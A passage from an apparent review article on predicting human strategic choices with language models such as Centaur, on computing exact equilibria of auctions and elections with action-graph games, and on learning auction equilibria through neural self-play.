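| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 1.48 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o without the prompts | 1.54 | 0.79 |

The agents predicted best, but the comparison was weak because both theories did worse than a blind guess. The cognitive hierarchy model assumes that players above level 0 never make errors, so it often puts most of its probability on a few numbers out of as many as 20. Noisy responses and a τ about half as large had fit Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled data better. Manning and Horton fairly point out that they had no data from the new games to set τ, but a quantal version with published parameters would have been a harder test. They preregistered the other comparisons but added the cognitive hierarchy one after readers of an early draft suggested it.

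Manning and Horton drew the games at random, so the averages apply to the whole family of 883,320. The averages don't measure how well the agents would predict choices in a negotiation, for example, or in a different population. When Manning and Horton ran close variants of the 11–20 game online, participants chose noticeably differently from the original students. In two of the three games with a direct counterpart, the agents predicted the new participants' choices better than the students' choices did.

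### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, the best-known fine-tuned model, which is built from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Binz and colleagues wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, covering more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each transcript contains the instructions and then, round by round, what the participant saw, chose and earned. They kept Llama's weights fixed and trained additional weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals. The training loss counted only the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict choices and not the text around them.

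The researchers trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest, then on experiments that were absent from the training data. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better. The cognitive models were built by hand for each kind of experiment.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
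| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A gambling task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning problems | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur gave a typical choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Memorisation of papers can't easily explain Centaur's lead over Llama, because both models first learned from the same text. The lead over the cognitive models is harder to interpret. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, note that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately, so testing them on new people puts them at a disadvantage. Centaur can pick up a new participant's habits from the earlier rounds in the transcript.

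### The dispute over shortcuts

People tend to repeat their choices, so a model can predict many of them from the previous ones without using any information about the task. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur does this on four of the tasks where it did best. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the sequence of choices was left. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with a command to always answer "J". Centaur largely ignored the command and again beat the cognitive models on all four.

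This last test is weaker than it looks, because Centaur is meant to predict what the participant will do, and the transcript shows a participant who keeps pressing other keys. A good predictor should conclude that this person isn't following the order. The other two tests show that much of Centaur's accuracy doesn't depend on the instructions, although it predicted significantly better with the full text in every case. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science, in *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, that the broader programme "is not refuted" but that the critics had shifted the burden of proof. The same article notes that Liu and Ding did not address Centaur's success with new participants. That success is a limited defence, because new participants in the same experiment have the same habits, which a shortcut can exploit.

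Oh and Gobet (2026) give the fullest reply in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on Centaur's data, then tested them on transcripts that kept the sequence of choices but replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with generic placeholders. By their measure, this removed 75.7% of what the models had learned, and it made the predictions worse than chance. The models therefore use the content of the task, but the figure may exaggerate how much. A model that only lacked information should fall to chance, not below it, so some of the loss probably came from the transcripts being unlike the training data.

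Results from Oh and Gobet are less encouraging about new experiments. Models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters matched a 70-billion-parameter Centaur on new participants. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat Qwen3-14B, the best model without fine-tuning, for these participants, but only three did so on 18 experiments outside the training data.

Predicting the next choice is also easier than simulating a whole participant. Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the odds swap after 50 rounds. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right, because real players switch only occasionally, but it will never switch when it plays on its own. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it had to continue from its own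 choices, it adapted weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. A standard learning model, not people, generated the choices to be predicted, but Centaur also failed to reproduce human patterns in two other tasks.

One of those was the horizon task, which measures whether people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that simulated participants earned about as much as real ones (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not depend on the number of remaining rounds in the way people's do. Similar average earnings are compatible with both results, but the claims about exploration conflict. A researcher who wants to try out an experiment on Centaur would need to know which is right.

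Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In a news report by O'Grady (2025), some point out that it can recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur proposes no mechanism and so cannot lead to a theory of the mind. Oh and Gobet accept that such models explain nothing about how people choose, but suggest using them to estimate how predictable people are, as researchers use the best network in the completeness measure. Binz and colleagues used Centaur in a similar way, to find choices that it predicted well and a simple rule did not. They then revised the rule into a readable model that fitted as well as Centaur.

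### Too little variation between simulated people

GPT-4o's concentration on 19 shekels is an extreme case of a common fault. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on data that included thousands of people's choices in economic games. The first two columns below show averages over nine tasks, some of which involve surveys and personality scores. The last column covers only one-round games and gives the average distance the predicted choices would have to move to match the human distribution.

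| Model | Spread, as a share of the human spread | Error in the average, in human standard deviations | Distance in one-round games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 26.7 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 | 21.3 |
| Centaur | 0.93 | 0.38 | 16.9 |

Resampling the human data gives a distance of about 2, so all of these models were far from reproducing how a population plays. Newer general models were not reliably better. DeepSeek V3.2, from 2025, matched Centaur's distance of 16.9 and did much better than Claude Opus 5, from July 2026.

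Fine-tuning on human choices seems to restore the missing variation, but Centaur ranked second of the 20 models at predicting distributions and only eighteenth at predicting individuals. Minimising the error on individuals can make the predicted distribution less accurate. If nothing about a person reveals which of many offers they will make, guessing the median offer for everybody gives the smallest average error but removes all the variation. Huang and colleagues improved both kinds of prediction by fine-tuning two models on a broader mix of data, though predictions of distributions improved far more (46% to 63%) than predictions of individuals (4% to 12%). They did not include hand-built models such as quantal cognitive hierarchy, so their results don't show whether language models now outperform behavioural game theory.

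Matching the spread of human choices also doesn't guarantee that simulated players change their behaviour over time as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that changing a model's settings recovers some of the human variation. But in a public goods game, where players repeatedly decide how much to pay into a shared pot, people's contributions fell from round to round while the models' stayed flat or rose.

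### Why a better player can be a worse predictor

A model that finds the best move will not predict the mistakes people make. In one experiment, people tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Their guesses averaged 36.73, so the best guess was about 24.5, but an ideal predictor of their choices would forecast guesses spread widely around 37.

Iuliia Alekseenko and colleagues gave this game to five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI* that the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24. A guess of 22 would have done well against those people but would have predicted their choices poorly. A guess of 2.80 would also have predicted them poorly, and it would win only against opponents who also reason many steps ahead. Among Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the larger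 ones guessed closer to the equilibrium of zero, and some of the smallest guessed at least as high as people do.

The same problem arises with the language models that won more often than people did in Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors study. A researcher who used one of these models as a stand-in for people would overestimate how quickly people spot a pattern.

Part of the cause may be that, after the initial training on text, companies train their models further to give correct and helpful answers. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others, which found that this later training makes models of many families and sizes less like people. Oh and Gobet therefore fine-tuned versions that had not gone through it.

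More capable models need not be worse at predicting people, because they can use their ability to work out what mistakes people will make. Alekseenko and colleagues found that their models guessed higher when the prompt described a player who scores badly on a test of reflective thinking, as people with low scores do. Paraphrasing the prompts did not change the main results, although the models were somewhat sensitive to how the task was framed. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned models to predict human choices instead of asking them to play, and the larger models in each family were clearly better at predicting choices in new experiments.

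## Computing the equilibria of a mechanism exactly

The models described so far predict what people will do. Someone who designs an auction or an election may also want to know what a set of rules leads to in equilibrium. For two advertisers with three possible bids, a small table was enough to find the equilibrium. Realistic rules are harder to analyse, so theorists often simplify them, for example by letting bids take any value or ignoring ties.

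In computational mechanism analysis, a person writes down the rules and the participants' preferences, and a program finds the equilibria. To compare two auction designs, an analyst draws many sets of preferences at random, solves the resulting games under each design, and compares the average revenue. The result holds only for that distribution of preferences, whereas a theorem could cover all of them. But if each design earns more in some cases, no theorem can establish that one always earns more, and the average is still informative.

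### Why size is the obstacle

In one example of a plurality vote, ten people each vote for candidate A, B or C. The candidate with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles ties. Each voter ranks the candidates either A, B, C or C, B, A, and receives 2 points if their first choice wins, 1 if B wins and 0 if their last choice wins.

With n voters and c candidates, the normal-form table has n payoffs for each of the cⁿ combinations of votes. That comes to 10·3¹⁰ = 590,490 entries here and about 70 billion with twenty voters. These figures ignore voters' types, which are their private rankings in this case. If voters don't know each other's rankings, a strategy must specify a vote for each ranking a voter might have. Each voter then has nine strategies, and the table has about 35 billion entries even with ten voters.

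Most of this is repetition, because a voter's payoff depends only on how many votes each candidate gets. For each action a voter can take, the other nine votes can split among the candidates in 55 ways, so a program needs only 165 payoffs for one ranking and 330 for both. Thompson and colleagues report that the general growth rate is nᶜ, which is 10³ here, instead of n·cⁿ.

### Drawing a game as a graph

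*Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Bhat, 2011) describes a format that stores games in this economical way. Each action is a node in a graph, and each player chooses one node. An arrow from one node to another means that the number of players who chose the first affects the payoff of anyone who chose the second. Each node has its own payoff table, with one entry for every possible combination of player counts on the nodes that point to it.

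The format exploits two kinds of structure. Anonymity means a player's payoff depends on how many others chose each action, but not on who they were. Context-specific independence means that once a player has chosen an action, only some of the other actions affect their payoff.

One of Jiang and colleagues' examples, ice cream vendors on a beach, has both kinds. In a simplified version, 20 vendors choose among 30 spots, and each competes only with vendors at the same spot or next to it. If no node has more than I incoming arrows, the number of payoffs is at most

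|A|·(n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)!·I!),

where |A| is the number of actions and n the number of players. Here I is 3, so the limit is 30 × 1,540 = 46,200. The normal-form table would have about 7 × 10³⁰ entries.

Most algorithms for finding equilibria spend their time calculating expected payoffs against opponents who randomise. Jiang and colleagues found a fast way to calculate these payoffs directly from the graph, so a program doesn't have to expand the compact description before solving the game. Suppose nine other voters each toss a coin to choose between A and B. There are 512 combinations of votes but only ten possible totals for A. The program adds one voter at a time and updates the probability of each total, so it never lists the combinations.

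The same solving algorithm then takes the same steps and reaches the same equilibrium, but much faster. In a game about choosing a level of education before entering the job market, it ran about 100 times faster with six players. With more than six, the normal-form version ran out of memory, while the graph version solved 16-player games in 24 minutes on average.

### The Positronic Economist

Experts originally had to design the graph for each mechanism by hand. The Positronic Economist builds it automatically from a Python description of the mechanism, which takes about twenty lines for the plurality vote.

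| Part | What the user specifies | In the plurality vote |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Participants | Ten voters |
| Setting | Possible outcomes | A, B or C wins |
| Setting | Types and their probabilities | Two rankings, each with a probability of 50% |
| Setting | Payoffs | 2, 1 or 0 points |
| Mechanism | Actions | Vote for A, B or C |
| Mechanism | How actions lead to an outcome | Count the votes and draw at random among the leaders |

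The program then builds the graph by white-box inference, which uses the structure visible in the user's code. It starts with one node for each combination of ranking and vote, six in all, and no arrows. It picks a node, such as a vote for A by someone who ranks A first, and tries to calculate the payoff. The calculation fails because the code requires the number of votes for A, which is not yet available there. The program therefore adds a counting node that totals the votes for A across both rankings, draws an arrow from it and tries again. The next attempts fail because the totals for B and C are missing, so the program adds counting nodes for them too. It can then fill in the table. Here are six of the 55 entries.

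| Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C | Result | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | A wins | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | A and B tie | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | A and C tie | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | B wins | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | B and C tie | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | C wins | 0 |

The program adds an arrow only when it cannot calculate a payoff without it. The graph's size depends on how the user writes the code. If the code uses a command that counts the votes for A, the program needs only the total. Looking up each ballot separately gives the same winner but hides this structure, so the table can become exponentially large.

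Black-box inference looks for structure that isn't visible in the code. It takes a finished graph, picks an arrow at random and checks whether removing it would change the game. If not, it cuts the arrow and shrinks the table. In a first-price auction, for example, bids below a player's own don't affect that player's payoff, so the method can remove the arrows from those bids.

### Size and running time

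Thompson and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of advertising auction and on an election in which each voter approves two of five candidates. Experts had already designed compact graphs for these games. White-box inference always produced a description much smaller than the normal form, and took half an hour or less for ten voters. Black-box inference then reduced the size much further only for the weighted second-price auction, described below. Black-box inference was too slow for games with more than five players when it had to start from the full normal-form table.

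The researchers then gave two solving algorithms an hour per game. The global Newton method changes the payoffs to create a game with a known equilibrium, then follows a path back to an equilibrium of the original game. Iterative best response starts from random actions and repeatedly switches one player to their best response until no player can gain by switching.

| Game | Global Newton method | Iterative best response |
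|---|---|---|
| First-price advertising auction | Typically minutes, even with ten bidders | Ran out of time on most games |
| Weighted second-price advertising auction | Typically minutes, even with ten bidders | Quick on every game |
| Two-approval election | Typically over an hour with more than six voters | Quick on nearly every game |

Iterative best response can find only equilibria without randomisation, and first-price auctions with discrete bids may have none. When none exists, the algorithm cycles endlessly. Real bids cycled in a similar way when search advertisers paid the amount they bid. Running both algorithms in parallel solved every game in the test except one first-price auction with four bidders. The test did not include games with private information, although the system can represent them.

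### Comparing advertising auctions

A search engine sells several advertising slots on each page of results, and advertisers pay per click. Yahoo! and its predecessor Overture first used a generalised first-price auction, which gives the best slot to the highest bidder and charges each winner its own bid. From 2002 Yahoo! used an unweighted second-price auction, in which each winner pays the next-highest bid. By 2007 the major search engines had settled on a weighted version, which multiplies each bid by the advertiser's quality score, roughly how likely users are to click on the ad.

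Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2017), in *Computational analysis of perfect-information position auctions*, asked whether this was a good choice. They drew advertisers' preferences from 13 distributions based on seven models in the literature, and built 7,800 games with five bidders, five slots and 30 possible bids. Finding the equilibria took about 15 months of processor time. The table shows averages for one distribution, with parameters fitted to real data. The first two columns of figures give results for the median equilibrium as shares of the maximum possible. Revenue is a share of the highest total value the slots could have for advertisers.

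| Auction | Value to advertisers | Clicks | Revenue in the worst, median and best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 92% | 84% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Unweighted second-price | 94% | 85% | 19%, 36%, 56% |
| Weighted second-price | 99.7% | 94% | 17%, 33%, 49% |

The weighted auction chose the best ads in this case and under nearly every other distribution, but it did not reliably earn more. Revenue differed much more between two equilibria of the same second-price auction than between designs, so a claim about which design earns more depends on which equilibrium the analyst assumes.

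Theorists had dealt with this by studying only envy-free equilibria, in which no advertiser would rather have another's slot at that advertiser's price. In standard models, these equilibria yield at least as much revenue as VCG, a benchmark auction that charges each winner the value the others lose because of that winner's presence. Thompson and Leyton-Brown found that once bids were discrete, most of their games had no envy-free equilibrium, although most had hundreds or thousands of other equilibria. Most equilibria earned less than VCG. The theoretical result is correct, but it covers only a small and often empty subset of the possible outcomes.

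The computed averages were also better than the theoretical worst cases. In one model, where users read down the page and may stop after any ad, five-slot auctions can have equilibria that achieve only 20% of the possible value. In the sampled games, the weighted auction always achieved more than 50% and almost always more than 80%.

### Too many equilibria in elections

Elections have even more equilibria. Suppose everyone in the plurality vote knows that five voters rank A first and five rank C first. If the winner leads by at least three votes, no voter can change the result alone, so nobody gains by switching. So at least 12,303 of the 59,049 possible combinations of votes are equilibria. In one of them, everybody votes for A, including the five voters who like A least.

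In *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria* (2013), Thompson, Lev and colleagues analysed 1,000 elections with ten voters, five candidates and random preferences. Each election had more than a million equilibria in which no voter randomised, so the researchers gave voters a bonus of a millionth of a point for voting truthfully. The bonus is too small to outweigh any chance of changing the winner, but it rules out equilibria in which people vote against their preferences for no reason. This left at most 30 equilibria per election, with a median of three, and about 1% of elections had none.

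With the same bonus, the example with three candidates has exactly three equilibria without randomisation.

| Voters who rank A first | Voters who rank C first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All vote for A | All vote for C | A and C tie |
| All vote for B | All vote for C | B and C tie |
| All vote for A | All vote for B | A and B tie |

In the second equilibrium, A's supporters get 0.5 points on average, compared with 1 if they all voted for A. But if only one of them switches to A, C wins. The rules and preferences don't determine which equilibrium will occur, so an analyst needs either a theory of how voters coordinate or evidence about what they expect.

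On average, 42% of the remaining equilibria elected the candidate who would have won if everyone had voted truthfully. Without the bonus, 22% did, which is about what chance would give with five candidates. The worst possible winner was ruled out in 93% of elections, but only 4% of elections had a single possible outcome.

Thompson, Lev and colleagues also studied voters who knew only how likely each ranking of the candidates was. Most equilibria were then contests between two candidates, with everyone voting for whichever of the two they preferred. In most of these elections, any two of the five candidates could be the contenders, even if everybody preferred a third candidate.

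### Why exact equilibria?

Thompson and colleagues set out their priorities for the Positronic Economist as three laws, modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Precision comes first, then speed, then saving human effort. They preferred exact solutions partly because auction theorists do. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also object, more substantively, to the main alternative, which estimates payoffs by simulation and lets players choose among a few strategies that an expert considers promising. An equilibrium of this reduced game may not be an equilibrium of the real mechanism, because a player might gain from a strategy that the expert left out.

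The voting study suggests another reason. If the solver had accepted any set of strategies from which nobody could gain more than a thousandth of a point, the bonus of a millionth would have had no effect and all million or more equilibria would have come back. A similar problem occurred in two of the elections with private rankings, where a voter's chance of affecting the result was so small that the computer's rounding hid it and the solver reported equilibria that weren't exact. The researchers left out those two elections.

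However, a solution is exact only for the game the user enters. Real search engines accept only discrete bids, usually whole cents, but 30 possible bids may be too few. In a model where clicks on lower slots are more likely to lead to sales, all three advertising auctions achieved less than 70% of the possible value, partly because even the smallest allowed bid was sometimes more than a click in the top slot was worth. When Thompson and Leyton-Brown allowed finer bids, the result improved greatly. For most other auctions, the results stabilised at about 20 possible bids, but those for the first-price auction kept changing.

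### Limits of the approach

The graph needs a node for every action of every type, which rules out some important mechanisms. An auction where people can bid on any package of 20 items has more than a million possible packages. Private information also makes the problem larger. Voters can rank five candidates in 120 ways, and there are about 7.5 × 10⁸³ strategies that specify a vote for each ranking. Thompson, Lev and colleagues therefore allowed only six rankings in each election with private preferences. For very large games, researchers have turned to neural networks that find approximate equilibria.

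A game with a small graph can still be hard to solve. In *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games*, Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2008) proved that even when the graph is a tree, if the number of different kinds of player is unlimited, deciding whether an equilibrium without randomisation exists is NP-complete, and finding one with randomisation, even approximately, is PPAD-complete. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all problems in either class quickly. The Positronic Economist relies on methods that are often fast in practice but aren't guaranteed to be.

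The Positronic Economist also covers only mechanisms in which everyone acts once, at the same time. *Computational tools for complex electronic auctions* (Newman, 2024), later work from the same group, extends computational comparisons of market designs to games with several stages. *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) uses a language model to turn a plain-language description of such a game into a game tree, which standard software can then solve. This makes it easier for people who don't program to analyse a game, but if the model translates the rules incorrectly, the software will find an exact equilibrium of the wrong game.

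Finally, the equilibria describe rational participants, and people in experiments often depart from equilibrium. Thompson and Leyton-Brown also assume that advertisers know each other's values. They argue that advertisers bid against each other up to millions of times a day and can adjust, but they acknowledge that bidders never observe those values directly. The assumption is harder to defend for elections, which are rare. In *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014) object that game-theoretic models of voting often make unrealistic assumptions about how voters behave and what they know. Lev and Rosenschein also worked on the plurality study.

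## Learning equilibria with neural networks

The Positronic Economist can't handle auctions in which values and bids can be any number, because it needs a list of every possible value and bid. Theorists have worked out the equilibrium bids for such auctions only in fairly simple cases. A neural network can approximate the equilibrium bids in other cases. It takes a bidder's value as input and outputs a bid. It learns through self-play, bidding repeatedly against other networks or copies of itself.

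Martin Bichler's group at the Technical University of Munich developed one such method, neural pseudogradient ascent. *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (Heidekrüger, Sutterer and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 21 auction settings. The group published a version for symmetric auctions in *Nature Machine Intelligence* the same year.

### Training by self-play

In each round of training, a program draws many sets of values, uses the networks to turn them into bids, runs the auctions and records each network's profit. It then changes each network's weights slightly to raise that network's average profit, treating the other networks as fixed. If training succeeds, the bids settle at an equilibrium.

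When all bidders share one strategy, each calculation must still hold the rivals' strategies fixed. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both bid a share k of their value. Each earns (1 − k)/3 on average, which is highest when k = 0, so training that changed both strategies together would lower both bids to zero. Calculating one bidder's gain while holding the other's strategy fixed preserves the incentive to outbid the other.

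Most networks train by backpropagation, which works backwards through a calculation to find how a small change in each weight would affect the result. This fails in auctions because a bidder's profit jumps at the point where they start to win. If a bidder with a value of 0.8 faces a rival bid of 0.3, any bid below 0.3 earns nothing, and changing it slightly makes no difference. Any bid above 0.3 wins, and raising it further only reduces the profit. The jump in profit from 0 to 0.5 doesn't show up in the slope on either side.

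Averaging these slopes over many auctions does not fix the problem. Suppose the rival bids half of their value, and a bidder with a value of 0.8 bids 0.2. The bidder wins 40% of the time, so the average slope is −0.4. But a higher bid would also win more often, which adds 1.2 to the slope, so the true slope of expected profit is +0.8 and backpropagation moves the bid in the wrong direction. When Heidekrüger and colleagues tried this method, every bidder ended up bidding zero at every value.

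Their solution is to measure profits instead of slopes. The program makes P copies of a bidder's network (usually 64) and adds small random numbers to the weights of each. It then measures each copy's average profit φₚ over about 260,000 simulated auctions and estimates the gradient as

(1 / (σ²P)) · Σ φₚ·εₚ,

where εₚ is the random change to copy p and σ is the typical size of the changes. The weights therefore move towards the copies that earned more. Suppose a strategy has only one weight, the share k, and both bidders currently use 0.45. A copy that uses 0.43 earns 0.1816 on average, and one that uses 0.47 earns 0.1840, so the update raises k. The profit from a single auction still jumps, but the average over many auctions changes smoothly, because a slightly higher bid wins a few more of them.

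The networks can be very small, with two hidden layers of ten units each. Heidekrüger and colleagues first train them to bid their full value, because a network that starts out bidding zero for every valuation may never learn to bid anything else.

Symmetry reduces the work further. If all bidders draw their values from the same distribution and have the same attitude to risk, a single network can represent all of them. In *Playing with symmetry with neural networks*, a commentary on the journal article, Parkes explains how symmetry also helps with the theory. With a shared strategy, the auction becomes a potential game, in which every bidder's improvement also raises one common function, so small improvements eventually lead to a local maximum of that function. This guarantees only a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy helps. A large change might still help, although the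 group's tests suggested that the equilibria it found were global.

### Results against known equilibria

Theorists had already derived an equilibrium for 18 of the 21 settings. The table shows results for some of the first-price auctions. The normal distribution has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Values and bidders | Typical distance from equilibrium bids | Average gain from the best deviation | Largest gain at any one value |
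|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10, 2 bidders | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Uniform from 0 to 10, 10 bidders | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 0.005 |
| Normal, 2 bidders | 0.37 | 0.044 | 0.44 |
| Normal, 10 bidders | 1.88 | 0.012 | 2.17 |

With uniform values, the learned bids are almost exactly right. With normally distributed values and ten bidders, they are typically off by 1.88, yet on average a bidder could gain only 0.012 by bidding differently. The method maximises average profit, so training does little to correct mistakes that rarely matter. A bidder with a low value almost never beats nine rivals, so bidding badly loses them little.

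The method also works for combinatorial auctions, in which people bid on packages of items. In a standard test case, two local companies each want one of two licences and a global company wants both. The local companies win only if their combined bids exceed the global company's bid, and each wants the other to pay most of the price. The networks matched the known equilibrium under each of three pricing rules. No exact equilibrium is known when winners pay their own bids, but the networks found strategies from which a local bidder could gain about 0.0009 by switching to another strategy and the global bidder 0.0016, compared with average profits of 0.149 and 0.426.

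In a larger auction with six bidders and six items, training took 81 minutes on one graphics processor. Heidekrüger and colleagues compare this with an earlier method by Vitor Bosshard and others, which used more than 54,000 processor hours. But the older method was more precise. By its estimate, no bidder could gain more than 0.0037 at any value, compared with 0.0109 for the networks.

### What a small ε shows

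When nobody knows the true equilibrium, an analyst can only check how much a bidder could gain by deviating. If no bidder can gain more than ε, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium. A small ε doesn't guarantee that the strategies are close to the true equilibrium, even in a first-price auction with two bidders and values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1.

In equilibrium, each bidder bids half of their value, as in the earlier advertising example. Suppose training stops early and both bidders bid 45% of their value. A bidder with a value of 0.8 then bids 0.36, wins 80% of the time and earns 0.352 on average. The best response to the rival's strategy is to bid 0.40, which wins 89% of the time and earns 0.356. Switching to it raises the bidder's average earnings by about 1%, even though the original bid was 10% too low.

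Averaged over all values, expected profit is 0.1833, and the best deviation raises it to 0.1850. So ε is 0.0017, or 0.9% of expected profit. For values up to 0.9, the gain from switching from a bid b to the best response is

(v/2 − b)² / 0.45.

Because the distance is squared, small errors barely reduce profit. If both bidders bid 1% too little instead of 10%, the possible gain falls from about 1% of profit to about 0.01%.

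The effect on the seller is larger. Average revenue is 0.300 when both bidders bid 45% of their value, compared with 0.333 in equilibrium. Whether ε is small enough therefore depends on the question, because an analyst who used the learned strategies to compare this auction with another could be wrong about revenue by 10%, even though neither bidder could gain more than 1% by changing strategy.

### Estimates and guarantees

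Measuring ε is difficult. Heidekrüger and colleagues try about a thousand alternative bids for each of several thousand sampled values, and calculate how much the best alternative would have earned against sampled rivals. A better bid could lie between the ones they try, and the sample may miss the value at which a bidder could gain most. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification (2018)* explains that checking more values never rules out a larger gain at an unchecked value.

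That paper instead works with intervals of values. Under certain assumptions, results at the two ends of an interval limit the possible gain everywhere inside it, so a finite number of checks gives a true upper bound on ε. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions (2024)* derives a bound from sampled auctions and a grid of bids. This bound could be wrong if the sample is unlucky, but the analyst can choose how small that risk is.

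### When does learning converge?

Self-play is not guaranteed to converge. In some games every learning rule of this kind fails to reach a Nash equilibrium, and strategies may cycle forever. One example is the all-pay auction, where everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the item. If the bidders know each other's values, each wants to bid slightly more than the other until the bids are no longer worthwhile, and then to drop to zero, so the only equilibria involve randomising. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness (2025)* reports that a gradient method failed to converge in this auction when bidders knew each other's values, but converged when the values were private.

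Budgets can also make equilibria hard to learn. Online advertisers often use software that multiplies every value by a constant to keep spending within a limit. According to *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding (2026)*, finding equilibrium constants is PPAD-hard, so efficient learning rules are unlikely to converge to them.

For several years, researchers could not explain why networks kept finding the equilibrium of the first-price auction, which violates the standard conditions for convergence. Two papers from late 2026 explain much of this success. *Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) starts from a general result about learners who, in the long run, do at least as well as they would have done with any fixed strategy. Their average play approaches a set of outcomes called coarse correlated equilibria. In first-price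 auctions this set can be large and include outcomes far from the competitive one, so the result doesn't explain why learners end up near the equilibrium.

Bürgermeister and colleagues defined a smaller set, which excludes any outcome that a certain class of gradient-like changes would improve on. They calculated its size for auctions with a finite number of values and bids. In many cases, the set shrank towards the single equilibrium as the steps between bids became finer, including cases where the older set stayed large. The calculations cover only particular distributions of values, and the researchers say a full theory is still missing.

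Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games*, proved convergence for a class of games that includes first-price auctions. In the two-bidder example, let α(v) be the bid that both players currently make at value v, and α′(v) its slope. The bid at each value then moves at the rate

−v + (v − α(v)) / α′(v).

The first term is the cost of paying more when the bidder wins, and the second is the benefit of winning more often. If both bid 45% of their value, the rate is −v + 0.55v/0.45 = 0.22v, so bids rise at every value. The two terms cancel when α(v) = v/2.

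For other starting points, some bids may be too high and others too low. Bichler and colleagues showed that learning both shifts these errors towards higher values and shrinks them, so the largest error always gets smaller. The strategy itself converges, not just its average over time. With two bidders, the upper bound on the error shrinks exponentially. With n ≥ 3 bidders, it shrinks only in proportion to t^(−1/(n−2)), where t is the learning time, so with ten bidders, halving the bound requires 256 times as much learning time. Learning is slow because low-value bidders get very little feedback. With ten bidders and values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, someone with a value of 0.3 has the highest value about once in 50,000 auctions.

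The proof assumes that all bidders share one strategy and that the bid at each value can move separately. A neural network doesn't meet the second condition, because changing a weight affects its bids at many values. The proof also doesn't cover bidders who learn independently, or risk-averse bidders. It does show that if the equilibrium strategy's slope is never too close to zero, bids near the equilibrium have a small ε, meaning that bidders can gain little by deviating. The converse, that bids with a small ε are near the equilibrium, fails in the 45% example.

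### Auctions with several stages

In a sequence of auctions, bidders learn from each result, so a strategy has to specify a bid for every value and every history. A small change in the first round can affect everything that follows. *Equilibrium Computation in Multi-Stage Auctions and Contests* (Pieroth, Kohring and Bichler, 2023) uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards.

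They first checked that the networks recovered known equilibria in sequential auctions, elimination contests and a model where one company sets its price before another. They then dropped assumptions that had made the theory manageable, for example by allowing risk aversion or correlated values. In sequential auctions, they found new equilibria in which identical bidders follow different strategies. A method that gives every bidder the same network would miss these equilibria.

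Pieroth and colleagues also designed a procedure for checking the results, and proved that its error shrinks with finer grids and more samples, provided small changes in what a bidder observes don't cause sudden jumps in their bids. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Sequential Auctions with Verification (2023)* splits the possible gain from deviating into a sum of gains at each stage, which are easier to bound. For auctions with many participants, *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation (2025)* has each bidder respond to the overall distribution of play instead of to each rival, so the problem no longer grows with every extra bidder.

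### Testing a rule change in a clock auction

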